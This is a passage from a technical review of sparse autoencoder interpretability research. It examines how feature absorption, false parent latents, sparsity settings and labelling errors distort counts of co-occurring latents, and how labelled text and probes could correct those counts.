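Clarke and colleagues found that joint firing fell with every increase in SAE width, while clusters became smaller and included a smaller share of the latents. Part of the fall in joint firing follows from the growing number of possible pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents levelled off at about 30 per token, which form 435 pairs. An SAE with 768 latents has about 295,000 possible pairs, so the average pair fires together on 0.15% of tokens. An SAE with 49,152 latents has 1.2 billion possible pairs, so the average joint frequency is about 4,100 times lower, regardless of the text.

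This also makes the widest SAEs hard to measure. In a sample of two million tokens, about the size that Clarke and colleagues used for some of their counts, the average pair in the widest SAE would fire together 0.7 times. Nearly half of all independent pairs with average frequencies would never fire together, so a count of zero is no evidence that two latents exclude each other. Cluster sizes are also hard to compare across SAEs. The procedure adjusts the cut-off for weak links until the largest cluster is small enough, so the cut-off may differ between SAEs.

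More informatively, pairs that fire together more often than independence predicts also became less common as width grew. Clarke and colleagues take this as a reassuring sign that latents in wider SAEs are more independent. This is plausible, because feature hedging in narrow SAEs can make unrelated latents appear related.

But absorption would also reduce joint firing, and so would composed latents, a possibility that Clarke and colleagues themselves raise. The two explanations agree about joint firing but differ on other measurements:

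| As width grows | If latents separate the features better | If specific latents absorb general ones |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing above the level of independence | Falls | Falls |
| Frequency of a general latent | Approaches the feature's true frequency | Falls below it |
| Share of a specific latent's firings that the general latent covers | Stays high | Falls |
| Direction of a specific latent | Loses parts of unrelated features | Gains part of the general feature's direction |

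The first-letter tests in Gemma Scope support the absorption column, since wider SAEs had higher absorption rates. Peng and colleagues' work on atomic features provides the most direct evidence for the other column. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents at a width of 4,000 had a match in each of five wider SAEs. For three known hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), every level was recovered best at one of the two largest widths. Some parents disappeared at intermediate widths and returned at larger ones.

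If language-model activations behave the same way, absorption may be a passing stage, and the earlier absorption tests may have stopped too soon. However, the theory predicts that lost parents return only when the SAE's sparsity is set suitably, which again requires some idea of how many features are active at once. A parent that returns may also still fail to fire when its child does. Peng and colleagues measure how well a feature's firings are recovered with an F1 score, which can stay high even when every joint firing is missing. Tracking the third row of the table across widths, using labelled parents and children, would settle the matter.

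### The effect of L0

In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues also found smaller clusters at lower L0s. For the phrases with "of", an SAE with an L0 of 22 had a cluster similar to that of the SAE with an L0 of 80, but its latents formed more distinct categories with less blending. The activations came from the same layer of the same model, so the amount of blending depends at least partly on the SAE.

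Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that setting L0 too low causes mixing even when features are only weakly correlated, whereas absorption needs a very strong correlation. An L0 that is too low can therefore distort many more pairs of features than absorption can. They also describe a design that chooses the number of active latents separately for each token, assuming that the features are as close to orthogonal as possible. Its L0 is much higher than researchers usually consider practical. Common settings may therefore be too low, though the design has another setting that could affect this result.

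### Clusters and sets of latents in 2026

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use clusters of latents to look for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in the data used to train chatbots. They recorded which latents fired in each sample and scored pairs by normalised mutual information, which measures how much one latent's firing reveals about the other's. They kept the top 1% of pairs and grouped the linked latents into 814 clusters.

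That number is a poor measure of how much structure a model has, because keeping the top 1% always leaves some links, even if all the latents are independent and the scores differ only through sampling noise. Mutual information also has no sign. Two latents that each fire in half of the samples get the maximum score of 1 whether they always fire together or never do. This hardly matters if a person will inspect the clusters, but it means that being in the same cluster is not evidence that latents co-occur.

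Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied the whole set of latents active on a word. If a yellow shovel is represented as a shovel that is also yellow, adding "yellow" should add latents without removing the ones for "shovel". They tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns or noun phrases. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone, and more adjectives switched off more latents. By contrast, when they combined known features in artificial data, sufficiently wide SAEs activated nearly the same latents for the combination as for the separate features.

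Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption, in which a specific latent such as "yellow shovel" replaces a more general one, explains at most part of the loss. The trends were similar across SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption. They also applied each SAE to earlier layers of the model and found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier. On the noun itself, about 80% of these latents now had scores close to zero before the SAE's cut-off, and few had strongly negative scores.

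The language model itself may cause a latent for shovels to stop firing after "yellow". The model reads the adjective before the noun, so the noun's activation does change, and some information may no longer be needed at that position. The effect appears across SAE designs, which fits this explanation but also fits an error common to all of them. TopK SAEs have an additional cause, because a new latent can fire only if another stops. In either case, being yellow and being a shovel look mutually exclusive, and this looks the same as absorption in the counts.

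### False parents

The usual statistic for hierarchy is activation coverage, the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires. *Tree SAE* shows that coverage can be nearly perfect for unrelated latents. Its examples come mostly from SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small.

One false parent is latent 3098, which fires on 20% of tokens. Its direction is close to the direction along which the activations vary most, and it has no clear meaning at the level of tokens. Yet it perfectly covers most of the rarer interpretable latents, firing whenever they do. Its high frequency is only part of the reason, since by chance it would cover just 20% of an unrelated latent's firings. The latent also belongs to a Tree SAE, which silences a child whenever its assigned parent is silent, so perfect coverage is automatic for any children assigned to it.

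The other example is latent 1343, which fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Under the coverage rule, its children include a latent for Monday, which makes sense, and latent 15275, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 15275 qualifies because the "time" latent fires weakly on these political words, and the rule counts any value above zero. The problem also occurs in a Matryoshka SAE, where one of two latents with a coverage of about 0.98 was unrelated to its supposed parent.

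Raising the threshold would remove the political child, but it could also remove true children. Under partial absorption, a real parent's latent fires weakly alongside its child's. A weak joint firing can therefore be noise or a trace of a hierarchy that the SAE has mostly hidden, and firing strength alone does not distinguish the two.

Frequent latents need a different remedy. Discarding them all would lose some that have an identifiable function. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined the latents in a model's final layer that were active on more than 10% of tokens and found that 21 of them, a fifth of the total, promoted or suppressed next words beginning with a particular letter.

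Peng and colleagues instead compare coverage with chance. They counted 114,762 parent-child pairs in which the parent covered the child and fired at least five times as often with the child as overall. A latent that fires on more than 20% of texts cannot qualify as a parent, because its coverage would have to exceed 1. This test excludes false parents like latent 3098, but also any real parent that is equally common, such as a feature for English prose in a mostly English collection.

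### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* adds a second test, based on directions. It requires the parent and the child to both help reconstruct the child's concept. If d* is the true direction of that concept and d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the two latents, all of length 1, the score is

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both latents point towards the concept. Under this test, the "time" latent remains a parent of the "Monday" latent but not of the political one. Latent 3098 fails the test with all ten children examined.

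Direction alone is not enough either. The latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" pointed even more closely towards the "Monday" concept than the "time" latent did. *Tree SAE* therefore requires both high coverage and a high reconstruction score. In ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also met the reconstruction condition more often, so coverage does carry some information about shared meaning, despite the false parents.

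Because d* is unknown, *Tree SAE* estimates it by training a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens. The probe's labels come from the SAE. If the latent misses some of its feature's occurrences or fires on something else, the direction the probe learns will reflect those errors. The test can show that two latents fit together, but not that the child latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

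In the two-dictionary example, the cosine between the probe's direction and the parent's decoder direction can't distinguish the correct dictionary from the absorbed one. The parent fires alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on another 10%. The child's latent fires on that 10% whether or not it has absorbed the parent, so the probe gets the same labels and finds the same direction in both cases. The parent's decoder direction is also the same in both. Only coverage differs, at 1 for the correct dictionary and 0 for the absorbed one.

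The cosine depends on the kind of probe. In this example, subtracting the average activation of the other tokens from that of the child's tokens gives a direction with a cosine of 0.55 to the parent. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups would use only the child's own direction, giving a cosine of 0, which would lead to rejecting a true parent.

A pair must pass both tests, so the reconstruction condition can only remove pairs from the list that coverage produces. It improves the list by removing false parents, but it cannot add a true parent that coverage missed because absorption kept that parent from firing.

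#### Hierarchies built into the SAE

Tree SAEs contain more pairs that pass both tests than the other designs in the comparison. This is useful, but it is weak evidence about the language model, because the design enforces coverage and the training loss encourages the reconstruction condition. Forcing the hierarchy can also introduce errors, because when the parent's latent misses a token on which its feature is present, the SAE silences the child too.

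*Tree SAE* also reports that children of the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time, and interprets this as a sign that they represent different aspects of the parent. That may be true, but a limit on active latents also discourages siblings from firing together. Some real siblings should co-occur often, since a text about a scientist can easily describe someone who is both a physicist and a Nobel laureate.

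A tree also allows each latent only one parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a latent have no parents, one or several, and tested the method on Gemma-2-2b. They list several sources of false links, including duplicate latents, similar directions and grandparents that look like parents. They accept a set of parents only if all of them fire on most of the child's tokens, their combined output resembles the child's, and the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.

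Their method then tries to undo absorption. With a single parent, it uses the identity

z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c (d_c − δd_p) + (z_p + δz_c) d_p

where the z's are the latent values and δ is the amount of the parent's direction contained in the child's. The right-hand side moves that amount back to the parent without changing the reconstruction. Under complete absorption z_p is 0 on the child's tokens, but after the change the parent's value is δz_c, so its coverage of the child rises from 0 to 1. The same reconstruction can therefore support opposite conclusions about hierarchy, depending on how the method divides the shared direction.

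Even this repair starts by using coverage to choose parents, so it would not select a completely absorbed parent, which fires on none of its child's tokens. It suits partial absorption better. Shen and colleagues alternate between updating the SAE and updating the graph of parents until both stop changing. The final graph is then consistent with the SAE, but because each has shaped the other, their agreement is not independent evidence about Gemma. Dorrell thinks researchers need tools that separate the SAE's contribution from the network's before they can judge whether features and superposition describe neural networks accurately.

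### Families from outside the SAE

*HiPACE* takes its hierarchies from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and places families such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" under "fruit". These families therefore don't depend on which latents fire. The paper tests whether they produce the patterns in an SAE that its theory of absorption predicts. In that theory, a family is more likely to collapse into one shared direction when its members are similar to one another.

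For each family, *HiPACE* derives a parent direction and several child directions from the activations of Pythia-160M. It measures how well the directions of the SAE's latents match the parent, then subtracts the average match for the children. A large gap means the SAE represents the parent better than the children. The theory predicts a smaller gap for families with a higher absorption threshold. Across 50 families, the correlation between gap and threshold, adjusted for family size, was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11.

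The researchers had chosen these measures after looking at the 50 families, so they fixed the procedure and repeated it on new families. The correlations were −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 at layer 11. As a null comparison, they replaced each family's children with words from other families. None of 500 such random groupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer.

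Randomised siblings are a better control than shuffled labels because they keep family size the same where possible and change only which members are grouped together. But they don't match word frequency, spelling similarity and depth in the hierarchy all at once, so one of these could still contribute. The correlations also come from only one language model and one set of TopK SAEs. Adding a parent direction to the model's activations raised its preference for the parent category by exactly as much as adding a child direction did. This ties the effect to the family as a whole but does not identify a separate parent feature.

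The successful measure is based on the latents' directions, not on when they fire. The researchers had preregistered a different measure, the share of a family's words on which the same latent was the most active. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, which they traced mainly to family size. *HiPACE* thus gives evidence, from families defined outside the SAE, that hierarchy affects the dictionary, but it does not estimate how often a parent feature fires when its child does.

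## Labelled text as an outside check and a means of correction

Most counts from real models compare latents with other latents, so they cannot reveal an error that all SAEs share. Labelled text provides an outside check. If a person, a language model or a spelling rule can identify a concept in the text, researchers can count how often it occurs, and with which other concepts, without using an SAE. They can also measure how often a latent misses its concept or fires without it. With those error rates, they can try to correct counts from much larger unlabelled collections.

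### Planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues tested whether latents pick up known correlations by planting some in a set of texts. They mixed 990 texts from the Pile with ten that a language model had written to contain an unusual pairing, such as Croatian with many emojis, the rules of baseball with slang, or conservative economic views in an academic tone. They ran the mixture through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, then searched for pairs of latents with a high NPMI but dissimilar descriptions, and found pairs that matched the planted ones. In an earlier post on the same method, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily report success with as few as ten planted texts among 10,000.

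Asking a language model to read the texts and list correlations was less reliable. When planted texts made up 1% of a 10,000-text collection, the model listed the baseball pairing in all ten batches of 1,000 but the Croatian pairing in only one.

A planted pairing is easy to find because it is close to a perfect correlation. If Croatian appears in ten of 1,000 texts, and emojis appear in those ten texts and ten others, the NPMI is 0.85. Finding such pairs is weak evidence that latents give the right value for a moderate correlation.

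Counting by document also makes absorption less visible, because a general latent has to fire only once in a document to count as present. If the latent misses half of its tokens at random, a count by token will be about half the true number, but a count by document will miss only 3% of the documents that contain five of those tokens.

The results were worse with SAEs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with about 65,000 latents recovered some planted correlations but with much more noise, and one with about 16,000 recovered none. Jiang and colleagues think the smaller SAE often lacked the latents it needed. For instance, none of its latent descriptions included "Croatian" or "Slavic".

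### Relabelling the pairs that latents suggest

Nobody knows the correct correlations in natural text in advance, so Jiang and colleagues used a language model to check the SAE's measurements. They took 5,000 internet comments from the Civil Comments dataset and 5,000 texts from the Pile, and selected pairs of latents with an NPMI above 0.6 and dissimilar descriptions. The language model then labelled 1,000 texts from each collection according to whether each latent's description applied, and the researchers recomputed the NPMI from these labels. Pairs found with the SAE generally scored higher than pairs from a language model or from a topic model, which finds groups of words that occur together. Most of the 100 randomly chosen latent pairs scored low.

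The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The appendix lists pairs that the language model had suggested, with their recomputed values. One pair is informal language and personal opinion. The judge found opinion in 86% of the informal comments and informal language in 81% of the opinionated ones, and the stated NPMI is 0.83. These three values determine the joint frequency, because

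P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) = P(i | j) × P(j | i) / P(i, j)

By this calculation, about 13% of comments have both properties and only 16% express an opinion, which is hard to believe of a comment section. The calculation probably divided counts from the 1,000 labelled comments by the 5,000 in the full dataset. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives both properties in 64% of comments, opinions in 79%, and an NPMI of about 0.21. The same mistake would also explain other entries, including some for the Pile.

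Such an error raises every score, especially for common concepts. Two unrelated concepts would get an NPMI of 0.54 instead of 0 if each occurs in half of the labelled texts, and 0.26 if each occurs in a tenth. If every method was scored with the same error, the SAE probably still leads, since a language model tends to suggest broad, common concepts, whose scores the error raises most.

The judge's answers also depend on the wording of the question. It found criticism of media bias in 56% of comments that refer to "fake news", but discussion of media bias in only 29% of comments that make accusations of "fake news". The judge was also instructed to mark a concept as present if the text was merely related to it, which can raise both frequencies and correlations.

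Relabelling can still expose exaggerated correlations. In a sample of chatbot responses, Nick and Lily found latents for offensive content and for storytelling that co-occurred with an NPMI above 0.8. When a judge labelled the responses for "offensive" and "narrative", the two labels co-occurred only moderately. The comparison is inexact because latents are often narrower than the concepts a person would name after reading their descriptions, and two narrow latents can be strongly correlated even if the broader concepts are not.

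#### What the judge never sees

Only pairs whose latents have a high NPMI reach the judge, so the check can find false correlations but not correlations that absorption has hidden.

The random pairs help little with this. The SAE's 61,521 latents with descriptions form 1.9 billion pairs. Even if none of 100 random pairs had been strongly correlated, up to about 3% of all pairs, or 57 million, could still be. A better test would start from a list of concepts chosen without the SAE, label a random sample of text for all of them, and compare every pair of concepts with the corresponding pair of latents.

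The labels are also not fully independent of the SAE, because the judge works from descriptions of latents. A language model writes each description after seeing ten texts on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not. Sometimes the description makes up for gaps in the latent. For example, a latent that fires on all S-words except "short" would probably still get the description "words starting with S", and the judge would then label the cases the latent missed. But if the latent fires on an odd mixture of texts, the description may name a concept that neither the latent nor the language model represents.

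### Exact labels from spelling

Labels based on spelling require neither the judge nor the descriptions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, all made up of English letters, by their first letter. They placed each token after two examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the latents of 36 SAEs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and six sparsity levels. For each letter, they took the latents that fire on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall.

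This gave 936 cases, one for each combination of SAE and letter. The latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases, meaning that it covered the letter and at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with that letter. In 55% of cases, the latent covered the letter and no other letter, but also fired on many extra tokens. In these cases, it typically caught 97% of the letter's tokens and fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead gave the same latent in 63% of cases and did not raise the share of close matches.

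Using such a latent to estimate the letter's frequency would give a figure 2.7 times too high, an error that the high hit rate does not reveal. A letter that starts 4% of tokens would seem to start about 11%, and only about 36% of the latent's firings would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues counted each token in the vocabulary once, so the factor of 2.7 does not carry over directly to running text, where a few common words could raise or lower it. The prompt also focuses the model on first letters, which ordinary text rarely does.

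The latent for a given first letter fires on 25–90% of the tokens that have that letter in second place but not first, and on only 3–27% of the tokens that have it in neither place. The latents for T and W can therefore fire together on tokens that begin with "tw". These false alarms make the two concepts appear to co-occur, although no token starts with both letters.

Spelling also supplies perfect hierarchies, since every token that starts with "st" starts with "s". Zhang and colleagues tested 58,104 such pairs by choosing a latent for each concept and checking whether the narrower concept's latent fired mainly on tokens where the broader concept's latent also fired. Only 0.8% of the pairs kept their hierarchy. In 39%, both concepts had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent's tokens contained the other's. The broader concept's latent usually fired on most of the narrower concept's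 tokens, so the hierarchy was lost mainly because the narrower concept had no suitable latent of its own.

The SAE's sparsity setting also changed the apparent hierarchy. In the widest TopK SAEs, the main latent for a letter fired 41% of the time that more specific latents did at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. The 99% is mostly a false-parent effect, caused by the main latent firing so often. At an L0 of 640, it fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, and only 16% of its firings were on its own letter.

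Zhang and colleagues also used written rules to check hierarchies among latents that match no letter. A language model described each latent in a pair, and the researchers tested the descriptions on new tokens. When the broader latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were a real category and its member, such as news media and Reuters, but when it fired on more than 10%, only 3% were. Of all the latents that lay within a broader one, 87% lay within one of these very frequent latents, so most of the apparent hierarchy in these SAEs does not match one that a person would recognise.

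The same tests show how uncertain descriptions are. The language model produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% of the latents had a rule that still worked on new tokens. A rule's score also depends on the test sample. A rule for the letter B's latent had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out samples with fixed numbers of tokens from each group, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Balanced samples understate the effect of false positives. If a latent fires on 97% of a concept's tokens and 7% of other tokens, 93% of its activations are correct when the concept makes up half the sample, but only about 36% are correct when it makes up 4%.

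### Correcting a single frequency

If the error rates are known, the frequency can be corrected. Let s be the hit rate, the share of a concept's tokens on which its latent fires, and let r be the false-alarm rate, the share of all other tokens on which it fires. If the concept's true frequency is p, the latent's frequency is

q = s·p + r·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − r) / (s − r)

Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and its latent always fires on those tokens but also fires wrongly on 1% of the others. The latent then fires on 1.099% of tokens, so the raw count is about 11 times the true count. The formula gives the correct 0.1% when r = 1%, but a frequency just below zero if r is wrongly estimated as 1.1%.

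Rare concepts therefore require very precise estimates of the error rates. Estimating the frequency to within about 10% would require a standard error of 0.01 percentage points for r, which takes about a million labelled tokens without the concept. Labelling a random sample and counting the concept directly would take only about 100,000 tokens.

Labelling only the tokens on which the latent fires takes much less work. In this example 9.1% of the firings are correct, and about 1,000 labels are enough to measure that share to within a tenth of its value. Multiplying the share by the latent's frequency gives the concept's frequency if the latent misses none of the concept's tokens. Misses are harder to find because they are among the silent tokens, those on which the latent doesn't fire. If the latent missed half of the concept's tokens, about 1 silent token in 2,000 would be a miss, and finding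 100 misses would take about 200,000 labels.

The error rates must also use the same unit as the count. If one firing is enough to mark a document, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token becomes 39% for a 500-token document, while misses become rarer, as in the planted texts. Rates from the letter study therefore could not correct per-document counts.

### Correcting a co-occurrence

For two concepts, it is easiest to work with the covariance, the joint frequency minus the product of the two separate frequencies. Suppose the detectors make independent errors, so that each latent's chance of firing depends only on its own concept and not on the other concept or the other latent. Latent 1 then fires with probability r₁ when its concept is absent and r₁ + (s₁ − r₁) when it is present, and likewise for latent 2. The constants r₁ and r₂ drop out of the covariance, which leaves

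observed covariance = (s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂) × true covariance

If each latent fires more often when its concept is present than when it is absent, both factors lie between 0 and 1. Errors of this kind therefore shrink the covariance without reversing its sign, and dividing the measured covariance by both factors recovers the true value.

The phi coefficient shrinks too, often by much more. The observed φ equals the true φ multiplied by two correlations, one between each concept and its own latent. For the concept that occurs 1 time in 1,000 and whose latent has a 1% false-alarm rate, that correlation is about 0.30. If both correlations are this low, the observed φ is about 9% of the true φ, so a true φ of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.045. Many weak correlations between rare latents could therefore reflect strong correlations between concepts, even without absorption.

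### Why absorption breaks the correction

Absorption violates the assumption that the errors are independent. In the parent-child example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%. Under full absorption, the parent's latent has no false alarms and a hit rate of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, while the child's latent makes no errors.

The true covariance is 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.06, and the observed one is 0 − 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03. Dividing by the hit rates of 0.75 and 1 gives −0.04, which is further from the truth than the raw value:

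| | Parent's frequency | Child's frequency | Joint frequency | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.06 |
| Latents | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Corrected with joint error rates | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

The separate correction restores the parent's frequency exactly, so checking each concept by itself would reveal no error. But the joint frequency is still wrong. The parent's latent misses only the parent's tokens where the child is also present, and it misses all of those, while the correction assumes that it misses a quarter of the parent's tokens whether or not the child is present.

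A table of errors for both concepts together corrects this. It records how often each combination of latents fires for each combination of concepts, so it is a small version of the error matrix E. Here, only the child's latent fires when both concepts are present, only the parent's latent fires when the parent is present alone, and neither fires when both concepts are absent. Both concepts are therefore present whenever the child's latent fires alone, and counting those tokens as joint occurrences gives the correct values in the last row.

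#### When the repair can be reused

The table has no entry for a child without its parent, because that never happens in the labelled text. If it happened in a new collection, the child's latent in the absorbed SAE would fire and the parent's would not, just as when both are present. The correction would therefore count every child as having a parent.

A joint correction carries some of the association from the labelled text into the new counts. This is safe for "short" and "starts with S", because spelling guarantees their association in any text. It is less safe for offensive language and religion, whose association may differ between two collections. Researchers would have to label some of the new text to find out whether it does.

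Joint tables also require a lot of labelled text. If two unrelated concepts each occur on 1% of tokens, they occur together on 1 in 10,000, so it takes about a million labelled tokens to get 100 joint examples. A single parent may need many tables. In the SAE that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely for this, the absorbing latents were mostly words or stems, and each accounted for only about 1% of a letter's missed tokens, although together they accounted for 50–71%. It is therefore feasible to build tables for a few important pairs, but not for every pair.

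Labels can at least show where joint tables are necessary. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if a latent for part of the letter fired and none of the letter's main latents did. Across the TopK SAEs, the share of absorbed tokens had a correlation of 0.975 with the absorption rate from the earlier method, which needs a trained classifier. The overall miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with absorption. Measuring absorption therefore requires knowing what else fires on the tokens a latent misses, as well as how many it misses.

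In TopK SAEs, the scores before the cut-off may still contain part of the missing information. With 20 latents active per token, the main latent for a letter had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. Counting positive scores instead of firings might recover many lost co-occurrences, though with more false alarms. Checking the results against labelled text could show whether the recovered co-occurrences outweigh the added false alarms.

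#### The same problem in content analysis

Social scientists face this problem when they label text with automatic classifiers and then study how the labels relate to other variables. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, simulated a classifier that was right 74% of the time but missed more cases and gave fewer false positives when the outcome was higher. The estimated effect of the classified variable on the outcome had the wrong sign. Absorption is similar, with the child feature in place of the outcome.

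Of four tested corrections that use hand-labelled data or summaries of the classifier's errors, only two gave the right answer as the data grew. Both take the outcome into account when modelling the errors. A correction based only on summary rates, comparable to a single s and r, did not give the right answer. The simulations needed only 100 to 400 hand-labelled cases, but the classified variable was present half the time. Concepts that occur on one token in a thousand would need far more labelled cases.

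A good F1 offers little protection against misleading results, according to TeBlunthuis and colleagues. They compared Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, with human labels on 448,000 comments. It had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79, but it disproportionately marked comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity as toxic. When they used its labels to study what predicts toxicity, they found that the number of likes had a small effect, which did not appear when they used human labels. Among 48 published studies that used such classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for the errors.

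The comments came from Civil Comments, the dataset in which Jiang and colleagues linked latents for offensive language to latents for race. If their language-model judge has the same tendency as Perspective, the link it confirms would be partly the judge's own error. Nick and Lily also used the dataset's original toxicity labels, so the finding depends less on the judge. A judge's labels still need the same scrutiny as a latent's firings, including a check of whether the judge's errors on one concept depend on the presence of the other. Agreement between several detectors can sometimes reveal error rates without labels, but this also requires assumptions about how the errors are related.

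### Concepts in the text and features in the model

Even perfect labels describe only the text. They show that a token starts with B, but not that the language model represents this fact when it processes the token.

In the letter study, the tokens that a letter's latent missed were mostly non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". No other latent had absorbed them. Zhang and colleagues found that the model encodes the first letter of these tokens weakly. The latent's failure to fire was an error when measured against spelling, but it may have accurately reflected the model's features.

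The extra tokens may also not be errors. Zhang and colleagues describe these latents as detecting roughly "the letter near the start". If the model has a feature for that, the latent's frequency could be close to the feature's, even though it is 2.7 times the letter's. Correcting it with labels for first letters would then improve the estimate for the text but worsen the estimate for the model. The first estimate is the useful one for searching a text collection with an SAE, and the second for studying how a model organises its concepts.

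A latent can closely match a label without responding to the labelled attribute itself. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out that the match may come from something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as the background of a picture. They tested this in vision models by building pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped, and checking whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes. Part of the better match comes from having more latents to choose from, which raises the score even for an untrained SAE.

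A similar test on text could separate many concepts that merely occur together, for example by changing a comment's tone but not its topic. It works less well for strict hierarchies. An experimenter can replace "short" with another S-word and see whether the "starts with S" latent begins to fire, but cannot remove the initial S and keep the word "short".

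## Probes and supervised dictionaries as a second instrument

Correcting a latent with labelled text still relies on the SAE for the measurement. The same labels can train a probe, a detector that reads the language model's activations directly. A probe is trained without the sparsity penalty that pushes an SAE to absorb one concept into another. But somebody chose its training examples, and concepts co-occur in those too.

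### From a probe to a count

A linear probe computes a score w · x + b from an activation x. Training, usually by logistic regression, converts the score into a probability and adjusts the direction w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. To count co-occurrences, researchers would train one probe per concept, run the probes over a large unlabelled text, and mark a concept as present wherever its score passes a threshold. They would then count the marks for each pair of concepts in the same four-cell table used for latent firings.

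Each probe is applied separately, so any number of them can fire on a token, and training does not reward the probe for "starts with S" for staying silent when the probe for "short" fires. On SynthSAEBench, where the true firings are known, probes also detected features better than SAEs did. However, the labels have to come from outside the SAE. The probes in *Tree SAE* are trained on latent firings, so they reproduce the latents' mistakes.

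A probe's success is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well by memorising which words carry a label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which test whether a probe can also learn a random label assigned to each word. Even a probe that passes this check may have found information that the model never uses. A perfect probe would only reproduce the labels, which describe the text and not necessarily the model's features.

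### A comparison over 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better probe inputs than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used the activation of each prompt's last token in Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

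To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, the study simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. On eight datasets with altered prompts, such as translations, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on activations.

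In one of the altered tasks, a latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on the English examples but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) The latent would badly undercount the concept in a collection of English and French text, although it may accurately detect a feature for the English phrase.

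An earlier study with favourable results for SAE probes pooled latents over all the tokens of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when using only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a suitable way to pool information across tokens.

These results favour probes for detecting a known concept, but AUC does not depend on a threshold, and a count does. Suppose the scores of positive and negative examples follow two normal curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.99. A threshold halfway between them gives a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a concept on 5% of tokens, the probe then fires about twice as often as it should, and this ratio grows as concepts get rarer. The unbalanced tests stopped at 5% positives, which is far more common than most features are likely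 to be. Correcting a probe's count for these errors is possible, but it takes as many labels as correcting a latent's.

None of the tests compared pairs of concepts, so they can't show whether a probe's errors depend on what else is present. They are also weak evidence about whether latents match the model's features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues note, even the true features might help a probe only slightly.

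High scores can also come from detecting the wrong property. In a task that required distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 while firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut and was most active on punctuation when run on other text. Anyone using either one to count AI-written passages would largely be counting punctuation.

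### Dictionaries built from known attributes

Unlike separate probes, a supervised dictionary rebuilds the activations from directions for labelled properties, so experimenters can test whether the model relies on them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for a single task in GPT-2 Small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" (the answer is "Mary"). Earlier research had found that the model does this using three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

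Each value of each attribute gets its own direction. For the answer "Mary", the direction is

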